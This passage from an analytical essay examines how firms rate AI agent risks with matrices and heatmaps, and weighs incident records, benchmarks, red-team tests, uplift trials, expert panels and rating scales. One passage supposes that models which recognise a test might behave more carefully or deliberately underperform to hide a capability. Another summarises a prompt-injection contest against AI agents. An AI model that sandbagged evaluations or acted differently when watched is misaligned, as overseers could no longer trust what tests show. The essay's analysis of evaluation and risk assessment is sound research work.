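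The rules for combining routes and objectives also introduce errors. If three independent routes each work 40% of the time, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.6³, or about 78%, but taking the highest probability gives 40%. If an attacker has to achieve two independent objectives, each with a 50% chance, the chance of achieving both is 25%, but taking the lowest probability gives 50%. Van hamme and colleagues acknowledge that their rule may underestimate risk when several moderate paths interact. They recommend also looking at all the feasible routes together, which would at least show that the sandbox had closed one.

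The tables don't account for how often someone might attempt an attack. The analyst first rules out attackers who lack a credible motive or means of access, then considers only whether an attack would work. A booking service with 50 customers would get the same rating for a malicious customer as one with 50,000, although the larger service has a thousand times as many people who might try.

### What to write beside a rating

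We can see most of these problems only because the two teams published their working. A firm's own record should let a colleague do the same checks a year later. *Agent risk registers* often contain too little detail for that. *AGENTSAFE* (2025), a governance framework for agents, includes a sample entry that links a capability to a risk, a category and an example. In the example, two medical agents approve a prescription without the required oversight. The entry has no column for likelihood or severity, so a rating added later would have neither recorded to support it.

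For the office agent's cell on messages and loss of privacy, a fuller record might look like this. The details are invented, and the levels are those the officer chose earlier:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Event and who is harmed | The agent emails one customer's personal file to another customer with a similar name; the first customer loses privacy |
| Inputs and rule | Likelihood Medium, severity High; MEDIUM on NIST's 2002 grid |
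| Period and use | One year, at about 500 messages a month |
| Safeguards assumed | Staff approve every message with an attachment; nothing checks the address |
| Evidence | Two near misses in a six-week trial |
| Weakest assumption | Staff open the attachment before approving |
| What would change the rating | If staff approve without looking, likelihood becomes High and the cell becomes HIGH |
| Rater, date and versions | Security officer, 3 March; second version of the agent, first version of the risk list |

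The last two rows are useful, though easy to skip. The entry on what would change the rating gives the manager something to monitor, in this case whether staff still open attachments. The versions matter because lists of risks change. Khoo and colleagues' text lists ten relevant risks for Researcher by number, but only three of them are among the nine marked as relevant on the score sheet. Two of the ten numbers don't exist in the published register. The sheet also scores one risk twice, with an impact of 1 and then 2. These errors make little difference in a hypothetical example, but in a real firm they could lead someone to install controls for the wrong risks.

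The record should also include the risks the team dropped, with their scores. The fact checker's team needed one of them again two steps later.

The record should also show who proposed each score, because a language model may have written the first draft. *ARCvisor* (Foo, Khoo and Lee, 2025) describes a tool that reads a description of an agent or its code, proposes ARC's impact and likelihood scores with reasons, and asks people to correct them. In a small pilot inside their organisation, participants rated its accuracy at 4.4 out of 5 on average, and all found that it cut assessment time by more than half. The accuracy figure measures how far participants agreed with the tool, since nobody compared its scores with an independent assessment. If the record keeps both the model's score and the reviewer's correction, an auditor can at least see how often the reviewer changed a score.

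## The evidence behind a rating

The officer's record for messages and loss of privacy cites two near misses in a six-week trial. That is more evidence than most heatmaps have. The near misses show that the agent can pick the wrong customer, but they don't establish how often it will do so or how much harm would follow.

The same difficulty affects most evidence about AI systems. A rating needs a likelihood and a severity, and much of the evidence concerns only capability:

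| Evidence | Capability | Likelihood | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident records | Yes, for what has already happened | Only with a count of uses | Yes, for harms someone has reported |
| Benchmarks | Yes | No | No |
| Red-team tests | Yes | Only the chance that an attempt succeeds | A little, from what the attacker reached |
| Trials with and without AI | Yes | Only the change that AI makes to one step | No |
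| Expert judgement | As opinion | As opinion | As opinion |

### Incident records

Incidents are the best evidence of severity, because the damage has occurred and somebody can count it. An incident also proves that every step from capability to harm can happen in practice.

Incident reports are much weaker evidence of likelihood. Nobody knows how many uses of AI passed without an incident, so a count such as the one in *Whose Risks Count?* can't be converted into a rate. Suppose a database held 40 incidents with agents that send email and 10 with agents that make payments. If firms had run two million email agents and only 50,000 payment agents, the payment agents would have the worse record, at 200 incidents per million agents against 20. Counts also rise when more people use AI or when journalists take more interest, even if the systems are no more dangerous.

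A single firm can use its own message count as the denominator for an error rate, though the evidence may be weaker than it hoped. At 500 messages a month, the office agent sent about 700 during the six-week trial. Suppose that none reached the wrong customer. If each message has the same independent chance *p* of going to the wrong customer, the chance of a trial with no errors is (1 − *p*)⁷⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.43%, or one message in 234. The trial is therefore good evidence against higher error rates, but not against lower ones. At 6,000 messages a year, one in 234 would still mean about 26 mistakes.

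A clean record is even weaker evidence when a capability is new. If the firm gave the agent the power to make payments last week, there has probably been no payment fraud mostly because the agent has made few or no payments.

### Benchmarks and red-team tests

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, produces one of the best-known measures of capability. It gives models a large set of tasks that people have also done, and grades each task's difficulty by how long the people took (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). A model's *time horizon* is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. In March 2025 the longest was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models had reached up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers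 by November 2026.

A time horizon alone doesn't justify writing HIGH beside "autonomous planning", because it measures the length of a task and no formula converts that into a chance of harm. A planner with a longer horizon may fail less often, but the firm may also trust it with bigger jobs, so that each failure does more harm. The horizon is also measured at a 50% success rate, and few firms would let an agent do work that it gets wrong half the time.

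Time horizons are themselves uncertain. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. A rise in the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examined errors in the human task times. A systematic error as large as the differences between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon of 27 hours could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

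METR still has to understand better how far test results carry over to ordinary work, according to its *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025). In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares estimates based on METR's measure with task lengths that OpenAI and Google report from inside their companies. At an 80% success rate, the estimates are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Some of the gap could come from Naam's use of a conversion from a second capability index. Even so, a firm should hesitate before using a benchmark horizon to describe how its own agent performs at work.

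A *red-team test*, in which people or programs deliberately try to make a system misbehave, comes closer to measuring likelihood. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou and colleagues, 2025) describes a public contest in which contestants submitted 1.8 million prompt-injection attacks against 22 AI agents in 44 realistic settings. More than 60,000 of the attacks, or about 3.3%, led an agent to break its rules, for instance by opening data without permission.

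This figure is the chance that an attempted attack works. The number of attempts matters at least as much. If each attempt succeeded independently 3.3% of the time, a customer who tried once would probably fail, but one who tried 100 times would have about a 97% chance of succeeding at least once. The contestants were also far more motivated to break the agents than a typical customer of the office firm. The firm therefore can't simply write 3.3% in the likelihood column, but it can conclude that a persistent attacker will probably succeed, which is a good reason to limit what the agent can access.

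Test results may also mislead if a model recognises the test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues showed models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Given one of each, the best model would pick out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human comparison group. The models dated from the first half of 2025, and a more capable model may well do better.

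Recognizing a test affects a model's rating only if the model then behaves differently. It might act more carefully than it does at work, and the officer would then rate the more careful behavior. It might also perform below its ability, which would hide a capability. Testers can make tests harder to recognize by using realistic files and messages, but they can't easily prove that this has worked.

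### Trials with and without AI

Researchers run *uplift trials* to measure how much a model adds to what people could do without it, which testing the model alone can't show. These trials randomly assign people to work with or without AI and compare the results. Most of them concern serious misuse, especially biological weapons.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a study that the research group Active Site ran between June and August 2025. The group gave 153 novices a series of laboratory tasks related to making a virus. Some could use only the internet, and others could also use language models. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core series, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group, or about four people out of 77 and five out of 76. However, the AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. A pooled analysis estimated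 a typical improvement of 1.4 times, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

A rater could accurately cite the first result to support a LOW rating or the second to support a MEDIUM. So few people finished that the trial could not distinguish a slight hindrance from more than a doubling of success. It also did not measure whether a real attacker would want to do this, could obtain materials or could carry out the later steps needed to cause harm. Nor does it offer evidence on severity, which depends on what the attacker makes and where it spreads.

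The design would suit the office firm. The firm could give two groups of staff the same batch of customer letters, one group with the agent and one without, and count the files that nearly go to the wrong person. If the unaided staff make just as many mistakes, the agent's MEDIUM rating reflects a risk the firm already had, which an ordinary heatmap wouldn't show because it has no row for how people did the work before.

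### The Delphi study of 272 experts

Many harms have no useful incident counts or trial results, so people rate them by judgement. The largest recent attempt to collect such judgements is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a study by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland. The researchers asked 272 experts from 37 countries about the 24 types of risk in Slattery and colleagues' catalogue.

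They used the *Delphi method*, which asks a panel the same questions several times and shows members each other's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them. Experts needed at least two years of relevant work or three substantial research contributions to qualify. Each expert rated only the risks they claimed to know about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

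For each risk, an expert spread 100 points over five severity levels, according to how likely they thought each level was within five years. This is better than asking for a single level, because an expert who expects modest harm but fears a disaster can record both. The experts did this for two scenarios. In *business as usual*, organisations and governments add no new safeguards against AI risks. In *pragmatic mitigations*, they make cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks.

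The severity scale had anchors for ten areas of harm. These are three of them, slightly shortened:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, negligible | None or minor injuries | Under $10,000 | None, or a contained breach of basic data |
| 2, minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Identifiable data on up to 1,000 people |
| 3, substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Identifiable data on up to 1 million people |
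| 4, severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | More than 1 million people, up to widespread surveillance |
| 5, catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to more than $10 trillion | Total surveillance state or global loss of privacy |

On the scale used by Saeri and colleagues, a loss of $50 billion falls between the top two levels, severe and catastrophic. The catastrophic level originally started at $10 billion, but they raised the threshold to $100 billion after a pilot test because some risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year. They left the severe level unchanged to avoid adding a sixth level. A harm that costs $10 billion a year adds up to $50 billion over the study's five years, so an expert who expected that total would have had to round it down to severe or up to catastrophic. The scale also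 doesn't specify whether losses are annual or cumulative, and at least one expert explained a rating in dollars per year.

The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe under business as usual. These five had the highest mean severity:

| Risk | Mean severity | Chance of catastrophe | 95% interval | Chance with mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9% to 26.4% | 12% |
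| Competitive dynamics (an AI race) | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0% to 21.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1% to 27.5% | 12% |
| Centralisation of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1% to 24.8% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9% to 18.1% | More than 5% |

Three risks tie at a mean of 3.49, so a heatmap based on the means would give them the same colour, although their chances of catastrophe differ by up to five percentage points. For example, one expert might divide 100 points among the five levels, from negligible to catastrophic, as 5, 15, 25, 35 and 20, and another as 3, 9, 33, 45 and 10. Both average 3.5, but the first thinks catastrophe twice as likely. Averaging also assumes that the levels are evenly spaced, which the dollar bands are not. However, the intervals overlap and different experts rated each risk, so the gap between the highest and lowest chances of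 catastrophe, 21.5% and 16.6%, may be partly due to who was on the panel.

Mitigations lowered the mean severity of every risk, by 0.36 to 0.53 points. Five risks still had a chance of catastrophe above 10%: the three in the table, environmental harm at 12%, and inequality and unemployment at 11%. No risk fell below 5%. Competitive dynamics improved the most among the top five, but Saeri and colleagues can't tell whether the experts thought it was easier to fix or whether its high starting figure left more room to fall. Their description of the mitigations was deliberately brief, so the experts may have pictured different policies.

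### How far to trust the panel

Saeri and colleagues describe the percentages as averages of the panel's beliefs, which nobody has calibrated against real frequencies. The percentages therefore only resemble the likelihoods that a risk matrix needs. Saeri and colleagues also warn that small changes to the severity anchors could move some risks across the 10% line.

Several of their other caveats suggest the figures may be too high. The panellists specialise in AI risk, and people who volunteer for such a study may worry more than their colleagues. Each rated their own field, which may especially concern them. They were not forecasters with a record of accurate predictions, and earlier research found that subject experts often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. Saeri and colleagues reply that their results agree with forecasting platforms to within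 an order of magnitude. This is only partly reassuring, because 2% and 20% are within an order of magnitude of each other, and a firm or government might treat them very differently.

The results depend on which experts are asked. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI* reports that University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about what worried them most, and found "a very different story" from the familiar warnings about human extinction. This is compatible with the Delphi panel's ratings, because someone can think a catastrophe has a 10% chance and still worry most about something else. The Delphi panel ranked overreliance on AI eighth among its top concerns but twentieth by severity. The larger survey also may not be more representative. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its own survey of researchers puts the London survey's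 response rate at 4%, against 15% for AI Impacts in 2023. In the Delphi study, 20% of the experts whose invitations the team could track completed the survey.

Vasco Grilo also objected, in a comment on Slattery's *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI* (2026), the post that announced the study. He asked whether the probabilities would change much if they covered every source of risk instead of only AI. If not, Grilo suggested, AI may not have increased the risks, and may just have become associated with them as its use spread. The objection has some merit, since cyberattacks and inequality would both exist without AI, but the study has no comparison group that could answer it. In a separate survey, Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, some respondents could hardly imagine a catastrophe that didn't involve AI, while others considered the non-AI routes substantial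 risks. An expert's idea of what counts as an AI catastrophe can therefore shift their estimate before they consider any evidence.

Two misreadings of these figures are common. One is to treat an average probability as a share of experts. International Business Times' *Scientists Were Asked About Top AI-Related Risks* (2026) continued its headline with "One In Five Think It Could Develop Dangerous Capabilities", but the 21.5% is the panel's average probability of catastrophic harm, not the share of experts who hold that view. The average would be the same whether every expert answered 21.5%, or about a fifth were certain and the rest saw no chance. The other misreading is to combine the risks as if they were independent. On that assumption, 18 risks with a 10% chance each would give about an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe (1 − 0.9¹⁸). But the risks overlap and probably rise and fall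 together, and Saeri and colleagues did not ask about the combined chance.

MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a public summary of the study, argues that most risk frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. That is a fair reason to take the results seriously, even after discounting them heavily for the experts' worry. But the results don't help a firm fill in the cells of its own risk matrix. For example, the office agent's HIGH rating concerns the personnel files of 200 staff, and a harm of that size would be minor on the study's privacy scale.

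### How ratings age

Even a well-supported rating describes the systems that existed when someone gathered the evidence. Kinniment and colleagues found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, they grow about 3.2-fold in six months and tenfold in a year. By the end of December, a firm that reviews its heatmap every January would be relying on evidence about models with roughly a tenth of the current horizon.

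The pace of growth has been hard to predict. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of an earlier update, also estimated growth at about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. It predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, but this had not happened by November 2026. The estimated doubling time is fairly robust, since it changed by less than 10% in every version of ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, even though the estimated horizons changed a great deal.

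Specialists find it difficult to keep up. On 14 January 2026, when the longest time horizon was about five hours, Ajeya Cotra predicted that the record would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By 5 March a new model had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, and Cotra, who by then worked at METR, wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her forecast was much too conservative. November's figure of up to 27 hours was close to the original forecast, but METR had changed its tasks by then, so the two numbers aren't strictly comparable.

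The March estimate had a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the model could already do nearly every task in the test. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that most of the original tasks had taken people eight hours or less. A test measures the strongest models least precisely, and theirs are the ratings that most need checking. An officer who sees that last year's model scored 60% and this year's scored 98% can tell that the newer model is better, but not by how much.

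Expert judgements go out of date in the same way. One panellist in the Delphi study supported a rating for misaligned AI by noting that models might complete engineering tasks of 40 to 80 hours by 2030. If the trend that Kinniment and colleagues measured continues from 27 hours, models would reach 40 hours in about two months and 80 in less than six, at least on benchmark tasks and with a 50% success rate. The panellist may have meant more reliable performance, which would take longer. Still, an assumption about 2030 might come true in 2027 without any change to the published probability.

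The rapid progress is mostly in work that a computer can check, so the officer should not multiply every likelihood by ten each year. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster improvement on three of four measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new tests for AI, its staff judged none of the tests useful. A rating for running code may therefore become outdated sooner than one for negotiating with suppliers.

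A rating can become wrong when the firm has changed nothing, because attackers get new models too. In MATRA's example, the booking service's filters reduced the risk of stolen customer records to Moderate (3), on the assumption that the malicious customer had low technical ability. Suppose an AI assistant now gives that customer moderate ability, while the developer's agent, data and filters stay the same. In the same lookup tables, the customer's fit for the routes that need moderate skill rises from Moderate to High, the likelihood rises from Low to Moderate, and the final rating becomes High (6).

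The officer's record should give the date of the evidence and the model it concerns as well as the date of the rating, because a rating signed in March 2026 may be based on a trial of models from summer 2025.

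## What the words and numbers on a rating scale mean

A rating is only a word or a small number, even when it is current and well supported. Firms often add up the cells, average a column, or multiply a likelihood score by a severity score. Whether the result means anything depends on what kind of scale the ratings form.

### Four kinds of scale

The usual classification comes from Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*. Stevens, a Harvard psychologist, counted any rule for assigning numerals to things as measurement, and distinguished four kinds of scale. Each kind allows everything the previous one does, and something more:

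| Scale | What the numbers record | Example | Changes that lose nothing | What one can calculate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Same or different | Football players' numbers | Any one-to-one swap | Counts, most common class |
| Ordinal | Order | Hardness of minerals | Any change that keeps the order | Median, percentiles |
| Interval | Equal differences | Temperature in Celsius | Multiplying by a positive constant and adding another | Mean, standard deviation |
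| Ratio | Equal ratios | Length, weight | Multiplying by a positive constant | "Twice as much" |

*Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) explains the principle behind the last two columns. Inches and centimetres are equally legitimate, so a conclusion about lengths shouldn't depend on which we use.

On an ordinal scale such as HIGH, MEDIUM and LOW, HIGH minus MEDIUM has no meaning. Replacing HIGH and MEDIUM with 3 and 2 makes the subtraction possible but adds no information about how far apart the levels are.

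Suppose one agent's table contains a HIGH and a LOW, and another's contains two MEDIUMs. If LOW, MEDIUM and HIGH count as 1, 2 and 3, both agents total 4. If they count as 1, 2 and 10, the first agent scores worse, 11 to 4. If they count as 1, 9 and 10, the second scores worse, 18 to 11. All three sets of numbers keep the ratings in order, so the ratings give no reason to prefer one set.

A firm can validly count its HIGH cells or find the highest rating in a row, because neither depends on the distances between ratings. Using ARC's thresholds is also valid, as is MATRA's rule of taking the highest likelihood among an attacker's routes. But when better filters reduce MATRA's rating for the booking service from 9 to 3, we can't conclude that two-thirds of the risk has gone.

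Stevens didn't want to ban averages of ordinal scores, since they often lead to useful results, but he warned that they are wrong to the extent that the steps between scores differ in size. The error might not matter much for a questionnaire about job satisfaction, but risk scales tend to have very unequal steps, as ARC's impact bands and the Delphi study's severity levels do.

Statisticians have long disputed the scheme. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, complain that its users ignore both the original criticisms and decades of later work on data analysis. Without settling this dispute, a firm can try a second set of labels and see whether its ranking changes.

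### Relabelling two risks

Multiplying scores is the most common calculation, and it can fail this test with only two risks. Risk A scores 1 for likelihood and 5 for severity. Risk B scores 2 and 3. The table ranks them in four ways:

| Method | Risk A | Risk B | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply, with levels labelled 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1 × 5 = 5 | 2 × 3 = 6 | B |
| Multiply, with levels labelled 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 | 1 × 16 = 16 | 2 × 4 = 8 | A |
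| Add, with levels labelled 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1 + 5 = 6 | 2 + 3 = 5 | A |
| Multiply, with levels labelled 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, so that the lowest product is worst | 5 × 1 = 5 | 4 × 3 = 12 | A |

The risks are the same under both sets of rising labels, which appear in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021), a catalogue of 24 problems. Krisper points out that people would hesitate to multiply the words "high" and "moderate" but will readily multiply the numbers that stand for them, and then asks, "what is the meaning of 6?"

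The right labels depend on the actual probabilities and losses. If each level on both scales is the same multiple of the level below, adding the level numbers ranks risks correctly, because it is equivalent to multiplying probability by loss. If the levels rise in equal steps from zero, multiplying the level numbers is reasonable. When one risk is higher on both scales, any set of positive, rising labels gives the same order. The labels matter when one risk is more likely and the other is worse, which is often when a manager most needs help.

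The office agent has such a pair. On NIST's 2002 grid, a missed deadline scores 0.5 × 50 = 25 and corrupted payment records score 0.1 × 100 = 10. The impact numbers have no unit. If NIST had labelled the impacts 1, 10 and 100 instead of 10, 50 and 100, the deadline would score 5 and the payment records would still score 10, so the firm would fix the payment records first.

Krisper also gives an example with known quantities. A car leaks half a litre of oil a week, and a plane leaks 100 litres every six months. On Krisper's four-level scales, the car scores 2 for impact and 3 for frequency, which multiply to 6, while the plane scores 4 and 1, which multiply to 4. The car scores higher even though the plane leaks nearly eight times as much, 200 litres a year against 26. Krisper mistakenly puts the car's leak at about 100 litres a year, so the example is stronger than Krisper realised.

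### Thirty papers from the oil industry

Oil and gas companies use such scores to make decisions about drilling and inspection. JPT's *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices* (2014) summarises a review by Philip Thomas, Reidar Bratvold and Eric Bickel. They found 527 papers on risk matrices in an industry database and kept only those from 2000 onwards that both recommended a matrix as best practice and demonstrated one. After they removed repeated examples, 30 were left.

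Five of the 30 gave the worst risks the lowest scores, and the other 25 gave them the highest. The direction of the scale can change the ranking, as the last row of the table above shows, even though the choice should be arbitrary. Oil IT's *Fatal flaws in risk matrix* reports a drilling example from Bratvold in which "severe losses" took priority over preventing a blowout until someone reversed the scale.

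Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel also varied the edges of the bands and found that small changes could reorder the risks. But the ranking in their test stayed the same when higher consequence scores meant worse consequences, as they did in most of the 30 papers. The instability may therefore be less common in practice than their general conclusion suggests. Even so, a small difference in an estimate can change the score of an individual risk near an edge. In ARC, an expected loss of $99,000 has an impact of 3 and one of $101,000 has an impact of 4.

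Their third complaint is that scores distort magnitudes. In one scheme, losses of $5 million to $20 million score 5 and anything larger scores 6. A $50 billion loss, roughly what BP lost in the Macondo blowout, would score the same as one just above $20 million. To measure the distortion, Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel borrowed Edward Tufte's *lie factor*, which compares the size of a difference in a graphic with its size in the data. None of the 30 papers contained enough data to calculate it, so the amount of distortion in those companies' matrices is unknown.

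A company can fix some of these problems by agreeing on one direction for its scores and splitting an open-ended top band, but it can't avoid having boundaries between bands. *The risk of using risk matrices* (2013), a master's thesis that also reviews 30 papers, goes too far in concluding that nobody can overcome these problems because they are inherent in the structure of a matrix.

### How readers take the words

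Rating risks with words instead of numbers avoids meaningless arithmetic on the ratings, but people disagree about what the words mean. The best evidence comes from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, which officially defines its probability words. "Very likely" means above 90%, "likely" above 66%, "unlikely" below 33% and "very unlikely" below 10%.

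Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty*, showed 223 volunteers sentences based on an IPCC report and asked what probability the report's writers had in mind. One group saw only the sentences. A second could also open the table of definitions at any time. Two more groups saw a numerical range beside each word. A quarter of the participants took "very likely" to mean less than 70%. Among people who saw no numbers in the sentences, the median estimate was 33% for both "unlikely" and "very unlikely". (Some of those sentences contained a second "not", which can't have helped.)

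The table of definitions made little difference. The share of answers whose whole range fell within the IPCC's band rose from 6% to 13.5%, excluding one phrase with no official definition. Putting numbers beside the words helped more, but 41% of best estimates still fell outside the official bands, down from 53%.

Budescu (2016), in *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*, reports that later work found the same pattern in 25 samples and 17 languages, with almost 11,000 responses. In every sample, people's estimates were closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Budescu and other researchers then based new bands on how Americans naturally used the words, and tested them on British and Australian answers. About 40% of the answers matched the new bands, compared with 26% for the IPCC's. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate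 science and intelligence analysis*, note that official dictionaries of probability words vary greatly and that researchers have tested only a few.

These readers were not risk managers, who may know their own firm's definitions better. But a legend at the bottom of a heatmap is much like the table of definitions that barely helped the readers, so the officer would do better to write "LOW likelihood (under 10% a year)" wherever the rating appears.

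### Whether raters agree

People who assign ratings often favour part of the scale. Smith et al. (2009), in *Risk Matrix Input Data Biases*, analysed matrices from industry and found that likelihood scores clustered towards the centre and consequence scores were systematically high. *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* cites an analysis by the risk consultant Douglas Hubbard, in which 75% of responses on five-point scales were 3 or 4. A scale used this way has little more than two levels, and moving a risk from 3 to 4 can lift it past a large share of the list. ARC's score sheets are an exception, as they contain hardly any middling likelihoods.

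Studies of agreement on AI systems give very different results, partly because they ask for different judgements. For *MedSkillAudit* (2026), two experts graded whether 75 add-on skills for medical research agents were fit for release, without first calibrating their standards, and gave the same grade to 37%. In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), two assessors used a written rubric to score the strength of safeguards from 0 to 3. They agreed exactly in 60% of 30 cases and were within one level in 97%. They disagreed mostly when a document described a safeguard but they had nothing concrete to inspect.

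"Within one level" is a generous standard. On a three-level scale, two people who choose at random will meet it 78% of the time. A one-level difference could also determine whether a firm releases its agent. The *Framework* also reports Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Kappa was 0.58 when the penalty for a disagreement grew in proportion to the number of levels between the two ratings, and 0.73 when it grew with the square of that number. The choice of penalty depends on how far apart the levels are, which an ordinal scale doesn't specify.

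*Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026), a security study of Google's protocol for payments by AI agents, reports the highest agreement. Eight raters applied a detailed rubric, and pairs of raters chose the same severity band 92.3% of the time. Only eight of the study's 48 threats reached the High band in any type of deployment, so some of this agreement may arise because most threats fell into the lower bands. Two raters who each randomly assigned 90% of threats to one band and the rest to another would agree 82% of the time.

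Rubrics seem to work best when raters can point to something specific. *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (2026) had several language models score the risks in medical answers. For categories that the rubric tied to particular wording, such as how an answer states a dose, agreement ranged from 0.53 to 0.71 on Krippendorff's alpha, another measure that corrects for chance. For two categories that needed clinical judgement, agreement was 0.31 and 0.19.

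People with clinical training don't necessarily do better. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 replies from AI models to invented messages about mental health. They were given written descriptions of every score and had a 90-minute session to calibrate their ratings. But only about 19% of the variation in their severity scores, and 16% in their likelihood scores, reflected differences between the replies. The rest came from the raters and from error. They disagreed more about replies on suicide and self-harm than about replies on attention disorders.

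These percentages overstate how much the psychiatrists disagreed. Across all the qualities they rated, scores typically deviated by about half a point on a five-point scale, and if most replies were similarly safe, there was little real variation to detect. The interviews are stronger evidence of disagreement. One psychiatrist looked first for direct harm, another asked whether a person in distress would keep seeking help, and the third gave most weight to the user's culture and circumstances. More training might narrow the gap, but the psychiatrists had different views of what a good reply should do, so the average of their scores represents none of those views.

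The psychiatrists' severity and likelihood scores were also correlated at 0.914. Jafari and colleagues conclude that the experts relied on an overall sense of risk instead of judging the two separately. A risk matrix filled in this way contains little more than one judgement. Krisper lists correlated inputs among the faults of risk scoring, because a second scale that nearly repeats the first adds almost no information.

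### Experiments with risk matrices

A main argument for risk matrices is that people find them easy to understand. Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues (2021), in *How People Understand Risk Matrices*, tested this in two randomised online experiments with 2,699 members of the British public. Participants saw one or two imaginary flood risks and answered 18 questions comparing risks, such as which one a council had reduced more. The likelihood and impact levels were nonlinear, as in the UK's National Risk Register, where each likelihood band is about five times the one below.

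In the first experiment, 1,426 people each saw one of four formats, chosen at random: a standard matrix (average score 7.60 out of 18), a matrix with square cells (7.20), a matrix whose cells grew towards the top right (7.75), or a short paragraph of text (7.21). Only the matrix with growing cells did significantly better than text, and the gain was small. Most people could find a risk's likelihood and impact on the grid, but they struggled to compare risks.

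The second experiment, with 1,273 people, also varied the labels. Half the participants saw levels labelled 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and half saw 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625. Both groups were told that each level was five times the one below. The average score was 7.61 with the 1-to-5 labels and 10.39 with the geometric ones. This was a moderate effect, and by far the largest in either experiment. The effect remained when Sutherland and colleagues left out the questions that people could answer by reading a number off the axis.

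The gain didn't depend on having a matrix. These are the average scores for people who saw the explanations in a separate key:

| Format | Labels 1 to 5 | Labels 1 to 625 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard matrix | 7.60 | 10.32 |
| Matrix with growing cells | 7.40 | 10.10 |
| Text | 7.23 | 10.91 |

Matrices with the key built into the display did better than text, but the text version left out some of the information. Sutherland and colleagues note that a matrix might be more useful with many risks than with the one or two they showed. Participants who already knew risk matrices did comparatively well with the standard design, so the results may not fully apply to a security officer.

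Geometric labels help people do the arithmetic, but the results are right only if the scale is accurate. The register's likelihood bands grow about fivefold at each step, but its impact levels are ordinal, and the experimenters simply told participants that each was five times worse than the last. A firm that adopted the labels without checking its own bands would repeat the relabelling mistake, and its readers would be more confident in the ratings.

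A capability-harm heatmap can't use this improvement directly, because it has no likelihood or severity axis to label. It also uses colours, which the experiments left out. The Winton Centre's *Can you use risk matrices to make rational decisions?*, a leaflet from the Cambridge group that ran the experiments, describes further studies in which coloured cells biased people towards changes that moved a risk from one colour to another. Highly numerate people were the most likely to show this bias. The leaflet advises against colour when the aim is to inform people rather than persuade them.

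### Defined bands and written anchors

Defenders of risk matrices blame many of these faults on poor definitions. Julian Talbot, who writes on risk management, objects that Cox's critique contains only one table of consequences, which he considers an inferior example, and no proper descriptions of likelihood. A good deal of evidence supports this defence. Readers came closer to the intended meaning when numbers appeared beside the words, and raters agreed more when a rubric listed definite things to look for.

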